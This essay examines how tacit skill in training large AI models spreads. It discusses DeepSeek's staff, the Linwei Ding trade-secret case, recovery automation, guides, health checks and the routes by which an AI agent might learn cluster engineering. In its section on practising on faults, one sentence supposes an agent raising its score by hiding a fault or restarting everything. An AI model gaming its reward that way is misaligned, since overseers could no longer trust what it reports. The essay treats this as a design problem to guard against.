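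Chip makers and cloud companies lend engineers to their customers. Engineers from Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, helped BigScience with the software used to train its BLOOM model. Vendors' engineers see faults on many customers' clusters, so they may recognise one that is new to a laboratory's own staff. Collins's two failed go-betweens knew the details of the laser but had never built one. A vendor's engineer who has repaired other clusters is a better teacher than they were, though she may never have been responsible for a whole run or for deciding whether a strange loss curve matters.

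Finally, experienced people leave to start companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023. A founding team can bring several specialties and the habit of working together. If Collins is right that some skill belongs to the group, a team that leaves together should carry more of it than the same people hired one by one. Turner would also expect the founders to do well, but would attribute this to their individual good habits and the adjustments they had already made to one another.

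### Did DeepSeek learn from papers?

Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. There is likewise no clear example of an organisation that learned to train large-scale AI models from publications, without help from anyone who had done it before. Meta's OPT team took its settings from the GPT-3 paper, but it belonged to a company with many experienced engineers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, is a more interesting case because it trained models close to the best in the world and seems to have hired very few people from the American companies ahead of it.

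*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. The catalogue had affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only Chinese affiliations recorded. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. In an update that the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, which covers seven papers and 356 authors, the share with only Chinese affiliations was similar, at 145 of the 271 whose affiliations were known (53.5%).

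Zegart and Johnston mainly asked whether the United States is losing its lead in talent, but for tacit knowledge, their list of American institutions is more useful than the totals. Most are universities. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't appear at all. A year at a university might teach someone a lot about machine learning, but few universities could have taught them to keep thousands of chips running.

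The catalogue has serious weaknesses for this purpose. It records only the institutions that people name on publications, so it would miss the three years an engineer spent running a company's cluster without publishing. It also seems to merge the records of people who share a name. Its American institutions include a children's hospital, several drug companies and a maker of fuel cells, which are unlikely to have trained a language-model engineer. Such errors would overstate the authors' American experience, while missing jobs would understate it.

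Engineers who have spent their whole careers in China may still have learned from experienced colleagues. At ByteDance, for example, they could learn a great deal about large clusters. If DeepSeek hired such people, the catalogue would still count them as home-grown. Applying Collins's test requires knowing whether they had worked with experienced engineers, which can't be determined from their nationality and universities.

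Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to reject the popular story that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The median author had 249 citations, and the 31 who appear on all five papers had a median of 501, against 338 for contributors to OpenAI's report on its o1 model. Many were therefore established researchers, but citation counts are weak evidence of skill with clusters, since someone who keeps a network running may publish almost nothing. Not all the authors were engineers, either. The V3 paper lists 30 people under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance.

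The company's own history gives a better idea of how it may have learned. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had already built clusters of thousands of chips. Its language models then grew in steps, which the summaries of its papers describe:

| Model | Paper published | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
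| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last column uses the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. By this measure, V3 took about four times as much arithmetic as the first model and about three times as much as V2. DeepSeek's engineers could therefore practise on each system before attempting the next. They reported that V3's training had no loss spikes they couldn't recover from, and that they never had to roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

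The core of the team also seems to have stayed together. By early 2025, 31 people had appeared on all five papers, and in the update, 31 again appear on all seven. A paper can credit people who have since left, so this is only weak evidence about who still works there. But it is consistent with a group that, like Braginsky's in Moscow, built its skill by working together, in this case on one model after another.

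Laboratories founded by veterans have no obvious advantage in speed. Anthropic described a 52-billion-parameter model in December 2021, less than a year after its founding, and DeepSeek described its 67-billion-parameter model within about a year of its own founding. But DeepSeek started two years later, when much more was available to read and copy. By then Meta had published its Llama models and the OPT logbook, and several companies had put their training software online. DeepSeek also had High-Flyer's clusters and money. Better documents may have saved DeepSeek as much time as experienced founders saved Anthropic, so the comparison can't show whether veterans save time.

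A new laboratory gets publications, open code, vendors' help and experienced recruits together, so outsiders can't tell which of them solved a given problem. Failed laboratories are also mostly invisible. If ten companies had read the same papers as DeepSeek and given up, few would have said so publicly. DeepSeek reported a smooth final run but not how many runs failed while its engineers were learning, which is the figure Collins wanted scientists to publish.

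DeepSeek's case makes it unlikely that a company needs people from the leading American laboratories to train a model at this scale. It does not show whether documents and practice would have been enough without help from experienced engineers in China.

### What Google's files were worth to Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, left with documents about the company's training clusters and planned to build a similar system elsewhere. From May 2022 until the following spring, he copied confidential files to a personal account. According to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026), prosecutors alleged that he hid this by pasting material into Apple's Notes program and turning the notes into PDFs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he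 resigned.

Accounts differ on how many files Linwei Ding took. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* says more than 1,000, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at the trial spoke of more than 500. The figure of 2,000 in some headlines probably refers to pages, since NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages.

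The files covered Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that combines thousands of chips into one training machine, and a custom network card. This is much of what a newcomer would want to read before building a training cluster.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended at the time that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison. The US government later sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s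 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan to build systems for training large models. Mint quotes a company document that cites experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and says, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This makes the job sound like copying, but Ding also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. His lawyer argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them.

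If both statements were true, the files were common inside Google but few people could use them. Neither man was neutral, however. Ding was raising money and had good reason to present himself as irreplaceable, and his lawyer needed the documents to look ordinary. Still, Ding expected investors to pay for his experience, and he doesn't seem to have thought that documents alone would persuade them.

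Zhisuan no longer operates, according to Ding's lawyers, but he had little time to use the files, so its closure doesn't show that they were useless. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, about three months after he left Google. The files were also far from a complete copy of Google's records. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, although at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen.

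Even if Zhisuan had succeeded, the case wouldn't have shown whether documents are enough on their own, because it would have had both the files and Ding, an engineer who had spent more than four years at Google. The Soviet bomb programme is a better comparison. It had documents from Los Alamos but not the laboratory's staff, and its scientists still had to repeat the American experiments.

Google's files would probably have been most useful to a company that already ran large clusters. Its engineers would have recognised which details were new and which settings applied only to Google's hardware. A beginner would have had more to learn from the files but would have been less able to judge which parts to trust, and much of the material concerned chips and network cards that Google had designed for itself. Documents and experience therefore seem to increase each other's value, so how much of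 the skill the files can pass on depends on who reads them.

### When software takes the practice away

Nuclear weapons designers began to lose their judgement when testing stopped. AI training runs haven't stopped, but engineers may get less practice at diagnosing faults because software now handles so many of them.

Meta's engineers restarted the OPT run by hand dozens of times. On the later Llama 3 405B run, software handled all but about four of the 419 failures, so an engineer on call for a quarter of that run would have handled one on average.

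Automation was worth it for that run. If each of the 419 failures had kept the cluster idle for an hour while someone investigated, Meta would have lost more than 17 of the run's 54 days, a delay few companies would accept to train junior staff.

Engineers learn to recognise unusual failures partly by dealing with many usual ones. If software clears the easy cases, a newcomer's first real fault may be one that the software couldn't handle and that her senior colleagues also find hard. The team's work improves as soon as the software arrives, but the loss of skill may not show until the engineers who learned without it have left. Companies also have only a weak incentive to prevent this loss, because an engineer they pay to train may take her skill to another laboratory.

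Recovery software can also remove the reason to find out what went wrong. After the hang at Argonne in May 2026, the engineers recovered their run without diagnosing the fault. If the same fault returns in a form that a restart doesn't clear, they will know little more about it than they did the first time.

AI assistants could have a similar effect on engineers. An engineer who pastes a log into a chatbot and gets the right answer can fix the fault without making the wrong guesses that would have taught her to tell it apart from similar ones. She also hasn't asked a colleague, who might have told her about other faults. If she checks the answer and asks for the reasoning, she may learn faster than she would have alone, but someone rushing to restart ten thousand chips is unlikely to take the time.

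People have always lost old skills as they gained new ones, and often nobody misses the old ones. Few engineers now need to know how OPT's scaling factor behaved, and laboratories that buy PCR machines don't need a technician with unusually skilled hands. Gusterson found that weapons designers developed different skills after testing ended.

New tools for training clusters create new skills in the same way. Whoever writes the recovery software and decides which faults it may handle alone needs to understand failures across thousands of jobs. The OpenAI engineers who used a ChatGPT script to classify a year of crashes learned a method of investigation that they could apply to other bugs. Newer staff may be better at such methods than senior engineers, so they could start to do some of the teaching.

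This answer works as long as the new skills cover the cases where the tools fail. Unlike a PCR machine, recovery software does only part of the job, though most of it, and engineers get less and less practice at the rest. The remaining faults can be expensive, and some set off no alarm, like the shuffling bug that Hugging Face's engineers recognised from past experience.

Training engineers could stay in practice much more cheaply than weapons designers can. A team can cause faults on purpose on a few spare machines and ask a newcomer to find them. It can give her the logs of an old failure, without the answer, and compare her reasoning with what the engineers did at the time. It can also have someone diagnose a sample of the failures that software has already cleared. These exercises would help little with faults that appear only at full scale, because causing one deliberately would mean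 interrupting the work of the whole cluster.

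## How much of the skill has been written down or built into software

Engineers have built part of what they know into recovery software, which can now do some of an engineer's work. They have also written guides, published records of their training runs and released scripts that test machines. Someone who reads a guide still has to do all the work it describes, but someone who installs recovery software may never need to learn how it works.

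### Guides

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free book from early 2025, explains how to train a model on anything from one chip to thousands. Part of the subject is arithmetic, which a reader can learn without help. One example is the memory a model needs for its activations, the intermediate results that chips keep from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. In bytes, it comes to

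L × s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

where L is the number of layers, s the number of tokens in each text, b the number of texts a chip handles at once, h the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and a the number of attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another).

In a model with about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, the activations for a single text of 4,096 tokens take up 104 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100. A text twice as long needs 380. The usual remedy is to discard many of the activations and recalculate them during the backward pass. A newcomer can learn all this before renting a chip. But Hugging Face points out that buffers and fragmentation also take up memory, which makes exact prediction hard, and suggests measuring memory use instead.

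How to split the model is harder to write down. Hugging Face's book gives a procedure: fit the model in memory, reach the intended batch size, then raise the speed. It also charts the fastest set-up found for each model size and number of machines. But the fastest set-up depends on the chips and the network, so Hugging Face tells readers they will always have to run a few experiments of their own. The benchmarks behind the charts used batches of 1 million tokens on at most 512 chips, although the book puts typical recent batches at 4 to 60 million tokens. Someone planning a run on 10,000 chips would have to extrapolate in both batch size and number of chips.

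Hugging Face ran over 16,000 experiments, including test runs, and the charts in its book come from about 4,100 of them. Its engineers presumably learned a lot about their cluster from the other 12,000, but little of that is in the book.

Google DeepMind's *How to Scale Your Model* teaches similar calculations, mainly for Google's chips. Hugging Face lists it as further reading, along with a handbook by the engineer Stas Bekman.

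Guides often give a number without the circumstances in which it applies. Foreman reserves 10 spare machines at Argonne for a job on 512, or about 2%. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, a 2024 account by Imbue, an AI company that set up a cluster of 4,088 H100s, recommends 10 to 20%. Each figure may suit its own site, because Argonne's spares have to last only until a job's allotted time runs out, whereas Imbue kept its cluster for months and often had machines out for repair. A reader with only one of these guides could easily copy a figure that is wrong for their own cluster.

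### Records of whole runs

Records of whole training runs, such as the public logbooks for OPT and BLOOM, include some of the context that guides leave out. Foreman's slides link to a page on each of Argonne's main runs, including the failed 80-billion-parameter run.

Argonne's optimizer tests illustrate why long runs are worth publishing. Of four optimizers tested for 1,000 steps on a 2-billion-parameter model, Muon reached the lowest loss, at 3.56, and SophiaG the highest, at 4.72. In long runs with batches 128 times as large, SophiaG reached the lowest loss and Muon diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens. If Foreman had published only the short test, a reader might have chosen Muon and lost weeks of work. His results give readers a reason to distrust short tests, but they don't show how to design a better one, because either the larger batch or the longer run could have caused the reversal.

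A record is also harder to use than a guide, because nobody has separated the important entries from the rest. An engineer who has seen a similar fault can search a logbook for it, but a beginner may not know what to search for.

### Scripts that test machines

People can benefit from a script without understanding it. When Imbue first set up its cluster, about 10% of the machines failed to boot, and a fault in any of more than 12,000 connections could slow the whole job. Its engineers turned what they learned into health checks and released most of the code. The checks confirm, for example, that a machine has the right number of chips, enough free disk space, and the right software on its network cards. The user gets a yes or no on whether to train on that machine. Imbue quotes the AI researcher Jonathan Frankle as saying on a podcast that "Nobody's released this," even though plenty of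 model weights were available.

Most of the checks test for a known fault. One instead compares every line of the machine's system log with a list of the kinds of line engineers expect, so it can catch a fault that nobody has seen before. To write that list, somebody had to learn what a healthy log looks like, and a team with different software would have to learn it again.

Imbue also describes how to find a bad machine when the checks have missed it. If a job on 48 machines fails, for example, the engineers treat the machines as a grid of six rows and eight columns and run a small job on each row and each column, 14 in all. If one row and one column fail, the bad machine is where they cross. With two bad machines, two rows and two columns may fail, which leaves four machines that could be at fault. Some faults also don't appear in a job on only six or eight machines, so this method misses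 them.

Scripts can't do the physical work. About a quarter of Imbue's machines had internal cables that needed reseating. A script can detect that a connection is running at a quarter of its proper width, but to reseat a chip, technicians had to slide a 200-pound server out of its rack, remove the cables and put everything back.

Engineers still have to decide when to run the slower tests. A test for random hangs can take 12 to 24 hours, so Imbue usually ran it only on new or suspect machines. Some machines had voltage problems only when the chips, network, processor and disks were all at full load, which rarely happened outside real training.

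Companies now package this kind of knowledge in software and services. According to Meta's *Getting Started*, users can install a suite of cluster health checks with one command. NVIDIA offers a tool that matches a description of a cluster against a library of validated configurations and produces exact software versions and settings. A newcomer can also rent a cluster from a company that runs the checks itself. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates such companies, considers health checks with automatic repair critical, but finds that they are often missing from clusters with AMD chips.

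### Diagnosing a slow run from its curve

Imbue also listed shapes that the MFU curve can take and the usual cause of each, which is closer to what an engineer learns to recognize by eye. It advises plotting every batch separately, because averaging hides the shape.

| MFU compared with what the team expects | Usual causes at Imbue |
|---|---|
| Below a tenth from the start | A dead network switch, or a bad link between a chip and its network card |
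| About 30% from the start | One machine with the wrong settings for sending data directly from chip to network |
| 60–80% from the start | Faulty network links, or a processor that is limiting its own speed |
| Tenfold drops for single batches, at regular intervals | Saving checkpoints or running evaluations |
| Tenfold drops for single batches, at random and rarely | Another program using the processor on one machine, or slow data loading |
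| A gradual sag that a restart cures | Automatic clearing of unused memory |
| A good start, then frequent dips to 70% | Overheating or power trouble |
| Slightly noisier than usual, at 90–100% | Unreliable links higher up in the network |

Collins would call much of this ostensive knowledge, and the list conveys a good part of it. A newcomer whose run is stuck at 30% would at least know where to look first. But several of the shapes suggest a network fault, which Imbue found especially hard to trace to one machine. To use the last row, an engineer also has to know how noisy a healthy curve is.

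The gradual sag took more work to explain. Profiling pointed to the clearing of unused memory rather than heat building up in the network switches, which could in theory also have caused it. Each process paused for this at its own time, and every pause held up all the other processes. If 500 processes each paused at random in one step out of 1,000, about 39% of steps would include a pause (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Imbue's engineers made all the machines clear unused memory at set intervals, and the sag disappeared. Anyone can now copy this fix without repeating the investigation.

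### Automatic recovery

Software that detects a fault and restarts the job is the nearest thing in this field to what Collins calls a turnkey method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, including the 419 unexpected ones that Foreman cites. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the rest. The cluster spent more than 90% of the period on useful training.

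Those figures amount to an unexpected interruption every three hours and significant manual work about once every 18 days. At most 5.4 days were lost, so each interruption took less than 17 minutes on average, even if interruptions caused all of that loss.

A newcomer who had read Imbue's rule of thumb could also have planned for roughly the right number of failures at Meta. The rule is that about 3% of machines with the newest chips break every week. With eight chips to a machine, Meta's 16,000 chips would fill about 2,000 machines, so the rule gives 60 breakdowns a week. Meta had about 54 unexpected interruptions a week. Imbue adds that the same few machines tend to break repeatedly, as they did at Lablup, and each team has to find out for itself which ones they are.

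*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that about 78% of the unexpected training interruptions had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Software can often handle such interruptions without an exact diagnosis, because replacing the machine and restarting from a checkpoint works for many different faults.

Most interruptions were therefore routine, but the count doesn't show how difficult the three exceptions were. If experts spent days on each, those three may have taken more skill than the other 416 together. The count also leaves out faults that never stop a run, such as the random-seed fault in SmolLM3. Harmless effects can take up time too. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the chips, and an engineer who didn't know this could spend days looking for a bug.

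ByteDance's ByteRobust, which Wan and colleagues described a year later, automates much of the diagnosis as well. A program on each machine watches for unusual readings and can run tests once the job has stopped. When necessary, it also records which line of code each process has reached and sends this to a central program for analysis. A controller then chooses the response, and if no machine needs replacing, it can update the code and restart the job in place. ByteRobust tries its remedies in a fixed order, the kind of thing a newcomer would once have had to learn from a colleague.

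Argonne's recovery software restarts hung jobs, swaps in spare machines, and resubmits a job after it crashes or its allotted time runs out. With this in place, Foreman says, the person who launches a run "can close the laptop".

His software also stops restarting a run if two attempts end without completing a single training step, because the configuration is probably wrong. The rule reflects useful experience, but it wouldn't have caught the problem with Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model, which completed several steps before each failure. In a case like that, an engineer still has to recognise that another restart would be pointless.

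### Optimizers that prevent loss spikes

A better optimizer could prevent loss spikes, so engineers would no longer have to judge whether to wait, skip some data or go back to a checkpoint. Researchers are still working on preventing spikes with Muon, which is popular because models often learn faster per step with it than with AdamW, the standard optimizer.

Muon makes each update about equally strong in every direction. *Musec* (2026) proposes a gentler rule, clip(w, D) = min{w, D}, which lowers any strength w above the threshold D to D and leaves the rest unchanged. This replaces an engineer's decision during a run with a setting that someone has to choose beforehand.

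*EnergyCal* (2026) addresses loss spikes in models that, like Beam, use only some of their parameters for each token. One experiment compares plain Muon with two adjusted versions, each from three random starting points. All nine runs, including the three with plain Muon, completed 10,000 steps. But the Muon run that diverged at Argonne would have lasted about 22,000 steps, at about 50 million tokens a step. A test of 10,000 steps can show that a method reduces spikes early in training, but not that it will keep a long run stable.

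Even defining a spike takes some judgement. ByteDance's software looks for a fivefold jump in the loss, whereas *EnergyCal* compares each loss with the median and typical spread of the previous 101 losses. This comparison adjusts to how noisy a run is, but a loss that rises and stays high soon raises the median, and the detector stops flagging it. *EnergyCal* therefore also reports the highest training loss and the final loss on separate test data. An engineer looking at the whole curve would notice such a rise without a rule.

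### Using AI to document a codebase

Experienced engineers seldom have time to write down everything they know, so Meta (2026) used AI agents to do it. The project covered a large data-processing system, not a training cluster. AI coding tools had been making changes to the system that ran but were subtly wrong, because the tools lacked what Meta calls tribal knowledge.

The agents read more than 4,100 files. For each part of the system they answered five questions: what it configures, how people usually change it, which non-obvious patterns cause failures, what other parts it depends on, and what knowledge is buried in its code comments. Other agents turned the answers into 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines, then criticised and corrected them.

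They documented more than 50 non-obvious patterns. For example, two modes used different names for the same operation, and mixing up the names produced wrong output with no error message. Some values were labeled "deprecated", but deleting them would have broken compatibility with older data.

In tests on six tasks, agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls (single actions such as opening a file). Meta also reports that some complex work that used to take about two days of research and asking engineers questions now takes about 30 minutes.

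The evidence that the guides are correct is weaker. The scores Meta's own critic agents gave them rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5 over three rounds of review, and a check confirmed that every file path in the guides existed. The tests covered only six tasks, and Meta calls them preliminary. An agent can also take fewer steps and still make the wrong change. One of Meta's figures seems wrong too: it puts all 59 guides at under 0.1% of the text a modern model can take in at once, but at about 1,000 tokens each they would fill 5.9% of a million-token limit.

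Meta mentions research in which AI-written guides made agents less successful on well-known open-source projects. It argues that models had already learned those projects in training, whereas its own code is private. This is plausible, but Meta reports no comparison of success rates with and without the guides on its own system, which would have tested the claim.

The agents learned this knowledge by reading files, so it must have been in the code or its comments, at least by implication, although Meta describes it as having lived only in engineers' heads. The agents made it much easier to find, as Eureka did for Xerox's technicians. But they couldn't have recovered something no engineer had put in a file, such as which alarms are safe to ignore. A newcomer with a stolen copy of the same files could use agents to produce similar guides.

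### What team size shows

A job that has become routine should need fewer people. Imbue trained a 70-billion-parameter model within a few months with what it calls a small team of researchers and engineers. It automated repairs because it didn't have enough people to keep doing them by hand.

This supports the view that much of the work has become routine, but the size of Imbue's team doesn't include the people outside the company whose skill was also necessary. Imbue thanks four outside companies for helping to set up the cluster. Dell tested and repaired machines, and data-centre staff cleaned and replaced network parts.

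A small team may also consist of veterans who each know a great deal. There were few American weapons designers, for example, even though their work was difficult. Each member of a small team also has to cover more specialties, so losing one could do more damage.

To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to give the same tools and guides to an equally small team of able engineers who had never trained a large model. If they took only a little longer than the veterans, the veterans' results would be mostly due to the tools. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

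### Why more isn't public

Companies keep much of this knowledge secret. Hugging Face complains that the techniques for coordinating thousands of chips are scattered across disconnected papers and often private codebases. Even a company that wants to share may not be free to do so. Imbue, for example, couldn't release one of its health checks because Dell had written it.

Writing a good guide also takes a lot of time and computing. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that the book took more than six months to develop and used a year of GPU computing time. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits when more people can train them. A laboratory that sells access to its own model would mostly help its rivals by publishing such a guide.

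Guides also go out of date as hardware changes. In early 2025, Hugging Face called training with 8-bit numbers experimental, and it already expected the next generation of chips to support 4-bit training, which would bring new stability problems.

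## How an AI system could acquire the skill

Engineers can write a health check only for a fault that somebody understands, so health checks can't capture skill that nobody can put into rules, such as judging that a noisy loss curve will settle by itself. AI researchers had the same trouble in the 1980s and 1990s with programs called expert systems. They interviewed experts and tried to turn the rules the experts followed into code, but the experts often couldn't state their rules. Collins (2024) points out in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that even good rules went out of date unless people kept rewriting them.

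People know more than they can tell, so programmers can't write instructions for much of what people do easily. The economist David Autor called this problem Polanyi's paradox. Machine learning offers a way around it because nobody has to state a rule. Developers give a program many examples, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them.

Collins lists five kinds of tacit knowledge. One is uncognized knowledge, an ability that its owner can't explain, and his example is speaking grammatically. Language models now write grammatically, though nobody gave them the rules. Collins agrees that they do this brilliantly, because nearly everyone whose text they learn from writes fluently. An AI system may therefore be able to learn a skill that nobody can state, if it has enough examples of people using it. For cluster engineering, it could learn from published text, records of engineers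 at work, its own practice, or working in a team.

### Reading what engineers have published

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing and code, which can include public guides, papers, logbooks and open-source software. They then train it to answer questions and use tools. Users can give the finished model other documents to read.

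Reading deals well with mismatched salience once somebody has written down the missing detail. A newcomer wouldn't know to ask whether a communication library enforces its timeout, but a model that has read Argonne's account can raise the point unasked. Reading also helps with what Collins, in his 2010 book, calls logistically demanding knowledge. His example is an old warehouseman who can't list where everything is but can find any part described to him. A computerised catalogue could do the same job, though keeping the warehouseman may be cheaper. Meta's agents did this sort of cataloguing when they wrote guides to the company's data-processing system.

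Text leaves out whatever companies conceal, and it conveys ostensive and uncognized knowledge poorly. A model can learn grammar from text because every English sentence uses it, but a paragraph about a loss spike only describes how somebody diagnosed it. Public code can contain unrecognized knowledge, as Hugging Face's old dataloader did. A model can reuse such code successfully without knowing which detail makes it work.

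Published text also lags behind what experts know. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that new ideas start in conversation among small groups of experts, and that the written literature becomes reliable only as the experts come to agree. People who had seen a working TEA laser copied its short lead before the field understood why the length mattered, so a model trained on papers would have learned about the lead only later. Because training infrastructure changes with each generation of chips, a model that relies on published text may have learned more about the previous generation's faults than the current one's.

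Collins and Thorne go further and argue that language models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an easy variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors. About a year later, models could solve it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new writing about the puzzle or to corrections made by hand. When they invented another variant, the models' answers again differed starkly from people's.

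This explanation may be right for much-discussed puzzles, but it is less convincing for skills that models practise, because a model can improve at a task with a checkable result even if nobody publishes a new solution. Collins and Thorne also expect models to solve their new variant before long, so success on it wouldn't count against their explanation. A better test would use a puzzle that stays unpublished.

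The discussion of "overshadowing" is more useful for cluster work. When one answer dominates the written record, models may keep giving it even after a small change to the question makes that answer nonsensical. A model could similarly give the usual diagnosis for a familiar-looking log and overlook the one line that rules it out. Engineers make this mistake too, as when Hugging Face's team twice wrongly suspected its hardware.

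Readers also need to know which sources to trust. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all chose not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised the style of a crank. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements by talking to one another, which language models can't do, though they allow that a model might happen to find similar criteria from text alone. This skill matters less for a training engineer, who can often test doubtful advice in a few minutes.

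### Learning from records of engineers at work

A laboratory has private records that show the skill in use. To train a model on them, developers would collect the messages in incident channels, engineers' commands and code changes, and the readings from every machine. They would line these up by time, so that each command appears beside what the engineer could see when she typed it. The model would learn to predict what the engineer did next, and developers would test it on incidents they had left out of training.

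Collins asks whether a machine has a worker's tacit knowledge if it replays the recorded movements the worker made while spray-painting a chair. The replay would fail if somebody moved the chair. A model trained on thousands of incidents can do better because it can respond to a new incident that partly resembles several old ones.

This route could convey some tacit knowledge of all five kinds. It avoids much of the problem of mismatched salience because nobody has to decide which details are worth mentioning. Private records also include details that companies conceal from outsiders. A curve stored with the engineer's response conveys some ostensive knowledge. The model can pick up useful habits that engineers have never noticed they have, as laser builders picked up the short lead. It might also learn some uncognized skill, as language models learned grammar.

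Learning from records misses whatever leaves no trace, such as an engineer glancing at a graph and dismissing it, or asking the person at the next desk. The records are also a poor guide to why she waited. Checkhov's patience was one of the most useful things the Glasgow group learned from him, but in a log of commands it would be hard to tell from a break.

A model trained this way also learns engineers' bad habits. It may learn that replacing machines cures hangs from records like Argonne's, where software replaced a machine that nobody had shown to be faulty. Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell's remark that an AI system's performance "appears human because it is human". A system that only imitates engineers will tend to be about as good as they are and to get the same faults wrong.

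### Practising on faults

Developers can go beyond imitation by letting an agent try things and learn from the results. The agent starts with a broken or slow job and tools such as a terminal. It runs tests, changes settings or restarts the job, and receives a score. Developers then adjust the model to make it more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. They need a score that the agent can't raise by hiding the fault or restarting everything. They can cause faults on a small cluster or in a simulator, but the agent practises only on faults that somebody thought to include.

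Machines have learned other skills through practice, without human examples. Collins notes that a program can become better than any person at chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself. An agent could therefore acquire ostensive and uncognized skill through practice, because it can find out how much is enough without anyone describing it. It could also rediscover unrecognized knowledge, as the Australian physicists may have done when they repeated the sapphire result without a teacher.

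Practice is a poor way to learn concealed facts or local details that a colleague could state in one sentence. For example, an agent wouldn't learn that a storage system moves training data during a run unless its practice cluster had such a system. Practice can also be very expensive, because some faults appear only in large training runs, whereas a game of chess costs almost nothing.

Suppose a fault appears in one large run in twenty. If p is the chance that it appears in any one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

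1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, an agent that has observed 20 runs has only a 64% chance of having seen the fault. The number of runs needed to reach a chosen chance c is

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, an agent must observe 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4). At one month per run, one after another, that takes almost five years. One example is rarely enough to learn from, and a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least three times requires 124 runs.

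Human engineers have the same problem, since one who has worked on five such runs has only a 23% chance of having met the fault. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which isn't true of runs that share software. A bug in a library may affect every run until somebody fixes it, and none afterwards.

Faults that also occur in small jobs are much easier to learn. ByteDance ran 778,135 jobs in three months, so even a fault that affected one job in 10,000 would have appeared about 78 times. An agent could quickly get more practice on such faults than any engineer, but still have almost no experience of those that appear only at the largest scale.

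### Working in the team

The remaining route is closest to an apprenticeship. Engineers first give the agent read-only access to their incident channel, monitoring and code. Later, it proposes commands for an engineer to approve, and the engineer explains what is wrong with the bad ones. The agent saves notes on each incident and searches them when the next one starts.

Working alongside engineers is probably the best remedy for mismatched salience. When the agent proposes something foolish, the engineer can see what it doesn't know. The agent can also ask why she ignored an alarm. Engineers may tell it things the company conceals from outsiders, and they can show it a graph as an example of too much noise.

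The agent's notes can hold only what it can put into words. If an engineer's corrections gradually improve the agent's sense of which curves look wrong, that improvement won't last beyond the task unless developers also retrain the model on the work. An agent that depends on notes alone will miss most uncognized skill, along with any unrecognized habits it doesn't happen to describe.

Collins has long argued that people gain expertise by joining a group. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he says that his books on artificial intelligence began from the idea that knowledge is socialisation, not the transmission of information. Collins and Thorne write that language models have no access to the conversations in which experts form their judgements, partly because nobody invites them. But Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation when the people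 involved already know one another. By that definition, an engineering team's incident channel is conversation, and a company can invite an agent into it. The agent would still miss anything the engineers said aloud that nobody recorded.

Collins and Thorne consider placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists so that it could pick up their understanding from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years. They think the model would lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which Collins also lacks. For a training engineer, the equivalent is probably years of ordinary work with networks, operating systems and other people's code. Reading about this work can't replace doing it, but an agent can practise much of it cheaply on a single machine.

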